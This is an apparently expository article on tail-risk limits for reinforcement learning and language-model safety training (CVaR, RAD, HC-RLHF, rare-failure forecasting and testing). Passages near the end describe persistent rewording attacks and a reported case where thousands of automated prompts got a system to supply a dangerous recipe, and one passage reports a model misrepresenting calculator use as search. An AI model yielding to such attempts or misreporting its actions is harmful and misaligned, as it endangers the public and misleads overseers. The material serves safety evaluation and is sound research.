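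First-order stochastic dominance compares two models without any weights. One model dominates another if its cost is no higher at every quantile:

$$Q_1(q)\le Q_2(q)\quad\text{for every }q$$

The dominant model is then at least as good on the mean, on every CVaR, and on every other spectral risk measure. But many pairs of models can't be ranked this way. Model B has the lower cost at the 99th percentile and model A at the 99.995th, so neither dominates.

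### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for robots. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the total reward that will follow. A common safe version adds a second critic that predicts the expected total cost. In *WCSAC* (worst-case soft actor-critic), Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) made this second critic also predict the spread of future costs, and put the limit on CVaR.

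A two-step task illustrates the case for limiting the worst outcomes. At each step, a robot can move, which earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, or stay still, which has no reward or cost. The expected total cost must not exceed 1.95. A policy that moves 90% of the time meets this limit, with an expected total of 1.8, but its total is 2 in 81% of runs. Applying the 1.95 limit to the average cost of the worst 10% of runs would keep that share below 10%. The example shows how often a policy can exceed a threshold that it meets on average, but it is little evidence about severe harm, since the robot exceeds the threshold by only 0.05.

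Sampling enough long runs to measure a tail directly is expensive, so Yang and colleagues assume that future costs follow a bell curve. If the critic predicts a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\mu+k_\alpha\,s$$

where $k_\alpha$ depends only on the tail fraction. It is 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. The multiplier on cost responds to this estimate instead of the average.

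A bell curve fits rare, severe harms poorly. Model B's costs have a standard deviation of 2, so the formula puts the average of its worst 1% at 5.35, when the true figure is 2. For the worst 0.1%, it gives 6.75, about a third of the true 20. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in a follow-up article, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, that the bell curve may underestimate costs. They added a critic that learns the quantiles directly, which made the robots more cautious and controlled risk better in complex environments.

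Enforcing the limit also depends on the critic's accuracy. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak and the robot exceeds the limit.

### When robots can meet a tail limit

Tetteh and Fleming tested how large these tails are and whether training can shrink them without making the robot useless. They used tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer benchmark in the style of Safety Gym, with the familiar cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if its ten highest-cost episodes averaged at most 25.

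On three navigation tasks with five standard algorithms, the worst 10% of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Despite the paper's title, only one of the nine combinations of task and algorithm was safe on average. CPO had a mean cost of 19 on the PointGoal1 task, which was within the budget, but its tail cost was 139 and its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms. Other experiments include better examples of a good average hiding a bad tail, such as a policy on a box-pushing task with a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204.

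They then tried four ways of tightening the constraint on navigation:

- The robot learned to predict where it could still avoid a violation, and pursued reward only there.
- The robot could see how much of its cost budget remained, and lost reward after overspending.
- The multiplier responded to the tail of recent episodes instead of the average.
- The critic learned quantiles of future cost for every state and action, and the actor's penalty used the worst of them.

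None of the 17 policies they measured on PointGoal1, including one with no constraint, kept the tail cost within the budget. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130.

Results were much better on running tasks, where the cost is 1 for every step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used the controller OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic with a tendency to explore actions that might be better than expected. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of four running tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth, where the remaining run had a tail of 28.3. It was not tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks.

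The success on running tasks doesn't depend on limiting the tail during training. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost was also tail-safe in every run on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Ordinary average limits also worked in some cases when they trained with a threshold of 5 or 10 instead of 25, but they tried this with only one random seed. Their implementation of worst-case soft actor-critic, with a fixed multiplier, was reliably tail-safe on two running tasks but failed on the other two, with an average tail of 180 on one of them.

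The tasks seem to differ in how often a policy can be safe and successful in the same episode. In 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in 100% of episodes on one running task and 99.5% on another, with high returns. On one navigation task, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On another, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return. Tetteh and Fleming describe this as an association, and say that the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling the tail. They succeeded only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so some other difference could be responsible. Frequent safe episodes aren't enough to control the tail, since in one test with two hazards in the room, 94% of episodes were within budget but the worst 10% still averaged 116.

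A language model can nearly always give a safe response, because it can refuse, but that response may not be useful. Most questions can be answered both safely and usefully, so ordinary chat is more like the running tasks. When the details that make an answer useful also make it dangerous, a strict tail limit may remove the useful answers, much as the tighter constraints stopped the navigating robots from reaching their goals.

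### Training on a language model's worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to a single reward that covers both quality and harm. Its method, risk-averse RLHF, has no cost model and no threshold. It trains the language model to maximise the average reward of its worst responses, but does not guarantee that those responses meet any standard.

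Each training step generates one response to every prompt in a batch, scores the responses, and trains the model on only the lowest-scoring fraction. Doing this from the start would give the model many failures and few successes to learn from. Training therefore begins with the whole batch and gradually narrows the selection, reaching the target fraction near the end. In the tests of different settings, the target fraction was between 20% and 40%.

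In a later paper, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the goal of risk-averse RLHF as raising the worst responses to each prompt:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(G(x,Y)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, $Y$ is a response sampled from the policy, and CVaR averages the lowest values because low rewards are bad. The algorithm that Chaudhary and colleagues published instead selects the worst responses across all the prompts in a batch. Suppose half the prompts are abusive and every response to them scores −2. The other half are polite, and responses to them score 1, except for an occasional insult that scores −1. The worst half of the batch then consists entirely of responses to abusive prompts, so the model never learns from the insults. Selecting the worst responses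 to each prompt separately would include them.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. One task was to finish film reviews positively, and the other two were to continue text from toxic-comment datasets without toxicity. The scores below are averages over the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better.

| Task | GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
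|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse RLHF outperformed ordinary RLHF in all three tasks, and in a single run on film reviews with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. But these results measure performance on difficult prompts, so they don't show whether the model became less likely to produce a rare bad response to an ordinary one. The trained model also sometimes succeeded by ignoring the prompt. In one sample, the prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the model continued the review by saying that the acting was fantastic.

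### One model with an adjustable tail

Risk-averse RLHF requires a new model for every tail fraction. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed training a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so that an operator can change it after training. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had used the same idea in reinforcement learning. The new method samples several responses to each prompt and, instead of sorting them, uses another formula for CVaR:

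$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_\eta\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\eta-G,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

$\eta$ acts as the edge of the tail. Take four equally likely responses with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and −6, and a tail fraction of 25%. With $\eta=2$, only the last response falls short, by 8. The average shortfall is 2, and dividing by 0.25 gives 8. Subtracting this from $\eta$ gives $2-8=-6$, the average of the worst quarter. A higher value such as $\eta=4$ gives −9, so it isn't the maximum. A small second network learns to predict the best $\eta$ for each prompt and tail fraction.

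To make the language model itself adjustable, Liu and colleagues add five sets of small changes to some of its parameters, and a network that mixes them according to the chosen fraction. This adds about 1% to the size of their main test model, Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. They trained it at tail fractions from 10% to 90%, then tested it at fractions it hadn't seen. One of the tasks used prompts from the Safe RLHF project and its unified cost model, with the sign reversed so that higher is safer:

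| Model | Average score in the worst 20% | Average score in the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, a separate model for each column | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separately trained ones, but so does the model trained only on the worst 10%, even when the test covers the worst 80%. Adjusting the fraction therefore had little benefit on this task, possibly because the task rewarded only low harm scores, so a model that refuses everything could do well. An adjustable fraction would matter more if caution made answers less useful. On film reviews, the model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.79 in the worst 80%, compared with 0.90 for the adjustable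 model, but the results varied between training runs by more than this difference.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the tail fraction and that the learned scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. They also warn that someone could choose a large tail fraction to make a model less cautious, and recommend that operators restrict the range of allowed values.

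### Comparing whole cost distributions

RAD, which Chittepu and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models but replaces the limit on average cost. It aims for a policy whose cost distribution dominates the reference policy's. Because exact dominance is hard to optimise, RAD adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\bigr)\,dq\ge\kappa$$

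The weights $w(q)$ determine which quantiles matter most. A uniform version treats them all equally, and a CVaR version counts only the worst 10%.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The current model gives two responses to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. The program pools the costs from all the prompts, sorts them, and calculates their quantiles. It does the same for the reference policy.
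3. It matches the two sets of quantiles and measures how far the new policy's costs lie below the reference's.
4. It gives each response a bonus for every improved quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, multiplied by that quantile's weight.
5. Training makes responses with a high reward and a large bonus more likely. A multiplier on the bonus rises while the total improvement is below $\kappa$ and falls once it is above.

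Suppose the reference policy's costs are −1, 2 and 9, and the new policy's are −8, −3 and 4. If we match the costs from lowest to highest, the improvements are 7, 5 and 5. With equal weights, the total is their average, about 5.7, which is below the target of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used.

The third step uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Matching a cost of $x$ in the new distribution to a cost of $y$ in the reference incurs a penalty of $\max(y-x,0)$. For single numbers, matching them in order always minimizes the total penalty, so that total equals the total improvement. But the best match can change abruptly when costs change slightly, and gradient-based training needs smooth changes. RAD therefore adds a term that spreads each match over several nearby costs, then finds the solution by repeatedly rescaling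 the table of matches (the Sinkhorn algorithm).

The bonus in step 4 depends on the rank of a response's cost and hardly at all on the cost's size. A response whose cost exceeds the highest quantile gets no bonus, whether that cost is 5 or 500. This is partly because RAD leaves out the density of costs around each quantile, which is unknown. The exact calculation would divide each quantile's contribution by that density, giving more weight to the tail, where costs are sparse.

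### What RAD's requirement guarantees

Chittepu and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the requirement satisfies

$$\rho_w(C_\pi)\le\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}})-\kappa+\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(Q_\pi(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q),\,0\bigr)\,dq$$

where $\rho_w$ is the risk measure that corresponds to the chosen weights. The last term adds up the quantiles that got worse. If none did, it is zero, and the risk falls by at least $\kappa$.

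But the requirement allows quantiles to get worse. Suppose the weights are uniform and the new policy lowers the cost by 11 at each of the lowest 95% of quantiles. The total improvement is $0.95\times 11=10.45$, which meets the target of 10 whatever happens to the worst 5%. If their costs rise by 300, the average cost of all responses rises by 4.55. The policy still meets the requirement, although it is worse than the reference both on average and in the tail.

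An ordinary limit requiring the average cost to fall by 10 would reject this policy. Every policy that meets such a limit also meets RAD's requirement with uniform weights, because the improvements must add up to at least the net fall in the average. The uniform version is therefore weaker than the kind of limit it was meant to strengthen. The CVaR version has the same gap further into the tail. If costs between the 90th and 99th percentiles fall by 12, the weighted improvement is 10.8, no matter how much costs rise in the worst 1%.

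Training doesn't directly correct this either. Once a quantile is worse than the reference, the maximum in the requirement is zero and small changes in the quantile leave it there, so apart from slight blurring in the matching step, the quantile contributes nothing to the bonus. It may still improve because the same network produces all the responses. Chittepu and colleagues expect the quantiles that got worse to recover as training converges, but they report only the difference between improvements and deteriorations, so it isn't clear whether this happens. A better requirement would limit the total deterioration. If that limit were zero and every quantile had a positive weight, the requirement would be equivalent to dominance.

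### RAD against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using seven sets of weights and three random seeds for each. Their cost model rated as safe 55% of the reference policy's responses to the test prompts and 93% of the responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a public set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For this test, the language model GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the Safe RLHF model's and chose the less harmful one.

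| Weights used by RAD | Rated safe | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| VaR, near the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang (another smooth curve) | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

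The uniform and CVaR versions differ only in their weights, so the gap between their safe rates (92% and 97%) is better evidence for tail weighting than the comparison with Safe RLHF, which used a different training algorithm. The gap isn't conclusive, because the uniform version's safe rate had a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. The costs are stronger evidence, since the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst 10%, as its weights should produce. By the reward model's scores, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four were about as helpful.

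HarmBench uses a separate judge, so it doesn't share the safe rates' problem of an undetermined zero point. The power and exponential versions succeeded most clearly there, winning about 30% and 28% of comparisons and losing about 20%. The CVaR version led by less than 4 points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of about 7 points in its win and loss rates. Yet CVaR gives the very worst responses ten times their weight in an ordinary average, while the power and exponential versions give them only about three times. So close control of the extreme tail probably isn't why these two versions did better on unfamiliar prompts.

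None of the versions puts much weight on rare harms. When 97% of responses are safe, the worst 10% are mostly safe too, and training can improve the average of that 10% by lowering the scores of responses that were already safe. A harm that occurs once in a million responses would make up one hundred-thousandth of the worst 10%.

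## Testing for harms too rare to appear in a sample

Developers have to judge from a limited number of responses whether a trained model meets a limit on an average, on every response or on a tail. A few thousand responses are enough for common harms. But if a harm occurs once in a million responses, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain no examples of it, whether or not the model meets its limit.

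### A statistical test before release

HC-RLHF adds a formal test to Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, released in June 2025, sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model on the first set, under a stricter version of the limit on average cost.
3. Generate responses to the test prompts, score them, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
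4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found", and leave the developer to decide what to do, such as going back to the base model.

The bound comes from Student's t-test:

$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the $m$ test costs, and $t$ depends on the accepted probability of error, $\delta$. The experiments used $\delta=0.1$ and 4,000 test prompts, for which $t$ is about 1.28. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the bound is about 0.2 above the measured average, so a model passes a limit of 0 only if its measured average is below about −0.2.

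The stricter limit in training makes the model likely to pass. Training requires the average cost plus $K$ standard deviations to be within the limit, where $K$ is four times the margin for a single training batch plus twice the margin for the final test. For a batch of 128 responses, $K$ is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 10, training therefore aims for an average 5 points below the limit, which is 25 times the margin required by the test. This extra room probably accounts for much of HC-RLHF's advantage over Safe RLHF, and a developer could get a similar effect by lowering Safe RLHF's threshold.

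The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They repeated the procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B and a limit of 0. Every candidate passed the test, and each one also met the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Because the test never rejected a candidate, these trials don't show that it would catch a bad one. With Llama3.2-3B, they tried five limits from 0 down to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. On 100 unseen prompts, a GPT-4 model judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

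Under the theorem behind the method, a run has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost is over the limit. More than 10% of returned models can still be over the limit, because some runs return no model. If training produced only candidates over the limit, up to one run in ten would still return a model, and every returned model would be over the limit. The theorem assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

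Most importantly, the confidence applies only to the average and gives no assurance about individual responses. For example, between 1% and 3% of the trained models' responses still scored as harmful.

### Why the t-test fails for rare, severe costs

Model B from the comparison of tail measures has a cost of 200 in one response out of 10,000 and zero in the rest, so its average cost is 0.02. If the limit is 0.01, a test with $\delta=0.1$ should pass this model at most 10% of the time. But 1,000 test responses contain no harmful case about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000}\approx0.905$. The measured average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the bound is zero and the model passes.

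A test on 4,000 responses would still pass it 67% of the time:

| Harmful cases in 4,000 responses | Probability | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0 |
| One | 27% | 0.05 |
| Two or more | 6% | 0.10 or more |

The t-test assumes that the measured average follows a bell curve around the true average, but when a sample contains very few harmful cases, the distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. The central limit theorem makes the distribution approximately bell-shaped in large samples, but here the sample has to be large enough to contain many harmful cases. An expected count of 100 would be enough, which at a rate of one harmful response in 10,000 would take a million responses.

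This problem probably doesn't affect HC-RLHF's published results much, because the method's learned scores aren't mostly zeros with an occasional 200. But if a developer replaced those scores with damage-based costs, the t-test would become unreliable.

The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It needs no bell curve, only costs that always lie between known values $a$ and $b$:

$$U=\bar C+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

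With 4,000 responses and costs between 0 and 200, the second term is 3.4, which is 170 times the model's true average cost. Shrinking it to 0.01 would take about 460 million responses.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more responses than necessary here because it allows for costs spread across the whole range. If the worst possible cost is 200, a model can't average more than 0.01 unless at least one response in 20,000 has a positive cost. About 46,000 responses, all with zero cost, would therefore establish the limit with 90% confidence. If the worst possible cost were 20,000, the number would rise to 4.6 million. Either calculation requires the developer to know the worst possible cost, which is hard for a system that can give advice on almost anything.

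### The rule of three

The same reasoning works for the probability of harm. If each response is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ responses are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: after $n$ responses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. HC-RLHF's 30 trials without a failure, for example, are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, which is what its theorem allows.

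For a service that gives 100 million responses a day, the rule has these consequences:

| Rate of harm to rule out | Harmful responses at that rate | Harmless test responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 a day | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 a day | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 a day | 300 million |
| 1 in 36.5 billion | 1 a year | 110 billion |

The last row amounts to three years of traffic without a failure. One failure in the sample raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 4.7 million responses. A person or an automatic judge also has to assess every response. If an automatic judge misses half of the harmful responses, the required number of responses doubles. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, people will have to check 3,000 false alarms among 3 million responses.

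OpenAI has run tests on roughly this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had a new model write a new one. An automatic grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million responses a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 500 times daily.

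For more common behaviours, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The rule of three doesn't account for such differences, because it covers only sampling error.

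### What a training batch can contain

Training algorithms work from much smaller samples than these. HC-RLHF generates 128 responses per step, 32 on each of four graphics cards. A one-in-a-million harm would appear about once in 7,800 such batches. In one pass through the 72,000 training prompts of the Llama experiment, it would have about a 13% chance of appearing.

Tail criteria have this problem as much as averages do. The worst 10% of a 128-response batch is about 13 responses, and the worst 1% is about one. The worst 0.1% is less than one response, so the batch can't distinguish it from the worst 1%. HC-RLHF estimates its average and standard deviation from the latest 256 costs on each card, or 1,024 in total. A CVaR estimate from the same pool could cover the worst 0.1%, but with only one response. A larger pool would extend further into the tail, but its older responses would come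 from earlier versions of the model.

If the batch contains no harmful response, training can only lower the scores of harmless ones, however small a tail fraction the developer writes into the objective. A formula for the shape of the tail, like the bell curve in worst-case soft actor-critic, replaces the missing data with an assumption that can't be checked against the batch.

### Forecasting from near misses

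The rule of three treats a response that was almost harmful in the same way as one that was nowhere near it. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025). They estimate each test query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually get a harmless answer, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

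They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with $p$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. Extending this line gives a forecast of the highest score among a much larger number of queries. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, such maxima follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

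Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
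| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A test that sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would very probably find no harmful answers. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces a harmful answer in about one of every 15 responses.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several Claude models were to answer with a specific sentence containing the key information. This probability can be calculated directly, without sampling, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

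The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

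In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. This test is closer to real misuse because an answer with the term counts however it is worded, although a key term doesn't guarantee usable instructions.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million queries a day requires extrapolating by five.

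The first assumption can fail even when both sets are random samples of the same traffic. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They explain that a small test set may contain none of a rare, riskier kind of prompt, so the fitted line describes only the other kinds. Jones and colleagues had used one language model to write all the queries on a topic, which probably made this problem less common.

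Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to retrain the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. On new sets of toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3.2 while changing the model very little. They also trained a simulated agent to cross a grid in which about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, and reduced the error by a factor of 14. However, the training needs a deployment-sized sample that includes the rare kinds of input. If a kind of harmful request is missing from that sample too, the method cannot make its risk predictable.

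### Making failures more common in tests

Engineers who test robots and vehicles in simulation can use importance sampling to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them to occur by chance. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car in one drive out of 10,000, and the car's software then fails to stop once in 1,000 times. Ordinary testing would need about 100 million simulated drives to observe ten collisions. An engineer can instead make a pedestrian step out in every drive, observe about ten collisions in 10,000 drives, and multiply the collision rate by 1/10,000 to correct for the added pedestrians.

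With multilevel splitting, an engineer doesn't need to know the dangerous situation in advance. The engineer runs 1,000 drives, keeps the 100 in which the car came closest to hitting something, and generates 1,000 variations of those. By repeating this seven times, the engineer can reach events with a probability of about $0.1^7$, or one in 10 million, after roughly 7,000 drives. The method works because distance measures how close each drive came to a collision.

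Both methods deliberately produce many failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Simulated collisions hurt nobody, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's models of tyres, sensors and pedestrians. Language-model developers can test the actual system instead of a simulated copy, but they lack both a good model of how often users send each kind of prompt and a measure of how close a harmless answer came to being harmful.

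Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to the responses to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample from this altered model $q$, and correct each harmful response by its probability under the original model $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid x)\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

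Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the altered model gives a harmful response 2,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It requires access to the model's weights. It could also supply the elicitation probabilities for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same use for its own method.

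These estimates vary greatly with the wording of a request. For one request about making somebody feel inferior, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was $5\times10^{-12}$. The most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.0015. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor measure of the risk when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

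*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applies a version of splitting to language models. Its method, RareTrap, generates prompts from random numbers, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, and varies their numbers to get more. It needs only the model's responses, and as few as 200 of them. Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessively long and repetitive output, whose severity a computer can easily measure. There is no such obvious way to measure how close a refusal to explain how to make a poison is to a harmful answer. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

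## Users who search for failures

An average limit, a tail limit and a test on sampled prompts all depend on users sending prompts like those in the developer's collection. That is a reasonable assumption for people who want help with an essay or a recipe, since they have no reason to look for the model's weak spots. But someone who wants instructions for making a poison has a reason to look for them, and will keep rewording the request until one version works.

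### A bad prompt and many attempts

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives a harmful response to prompt $x$. Suppose that model C always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while model D fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt. For both models,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[p(x)]=0.001$$

If every harmful response costs 1, the models also have identical cost distributions, so any tail measure over pooled responses is the same for both. But a hostile user who finds one of C's bad prompts gets a harmful response every time and can share the prompt with others. A user drawing prompts at random would need about 1,000 tries to find one. Someone who knows what kinds of wording tend to work would probably need far fewer.

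A limit of 0.1% on each prompt's failure rate would reject model C and accept model D. It still wouldn't stop a persistent user, because the chance of at least one harmful response in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% |

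Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model that recognises a request may refuse every version of it, while a user who learns from the refusals may succeed sooner than the table suggests.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, asked an AI system for a dangerous recipe, and it refused. They then sent thousands of automated prompts, and the system eventually supplied the materials, equipment and steps. A test with one attempt per question would have recorded a refusal.

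A provider can respond by limiting attempts. To keep a user's chance of success below 5% over 300 attempts, the failure rate has to be below about 0.017%. If the provider suspends the account after ten attempts, a failure rate of 0.5% is low enough, but the user can get more attempts by opening another account.

### Limiting the worst permitted prompt

The alternative to an average over prompts is a limit on the worst prompt in a permitted set $\mathcal{X}$:

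$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[C(y,x)\right]\le d$$

This applies the per-prompt limit to a chosen set of prompts. How often people send each prompt no longer matters, but repeated attempts remain a problem unless $d$ is very small or the cost of each response has its own limit.

Robust control uses the same kind of objective, with wind, friction or sensor error as the opponent. Suppose that a drone's controller halves its distance $e_t$ from the planned path at every step, and that a gust $w_t$ can push it at most 0.2 metres per step:

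$$e_{t+1}=0.5\,e_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.2$$

If the drone starts on the path, the error can never exceed $0.2/(1-0.5)=0.4$ metres, so a drone whose path stays 0.5 metres from a wall can't hit it, whatever the pattern of gusts. The proof assumes that each gust has limited strength and that a bounded push has a bounded effect, but it doesn't require wind statistics.

A developer can cap the length of a prompt, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even ten tokens allow about $10^{45}$ combinations, and a short prompt can be as dangerous as a long one. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of strength, because adding "not" can reverse a request, while translating it changes every word but keeps the meaning. The same problem limits SmoothLLM, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which Pandit and colleagues note covers variations in the input text but not in the intent behind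 it.

A developer could instead define $\mathcal{X}$ by meaning, for example as every prompt that asks for instructions for a poison. Deciding which prompts belong to the set then requires a judge that recognises the request in any wording, and a developer with such a judge could simply block those prompts. Including every possible prompt in $\mathcal{X}$ removes the need for a judge but makes the limit too strict, because the set would then contain prompts that already include the instructions and ask only for a spelling check.

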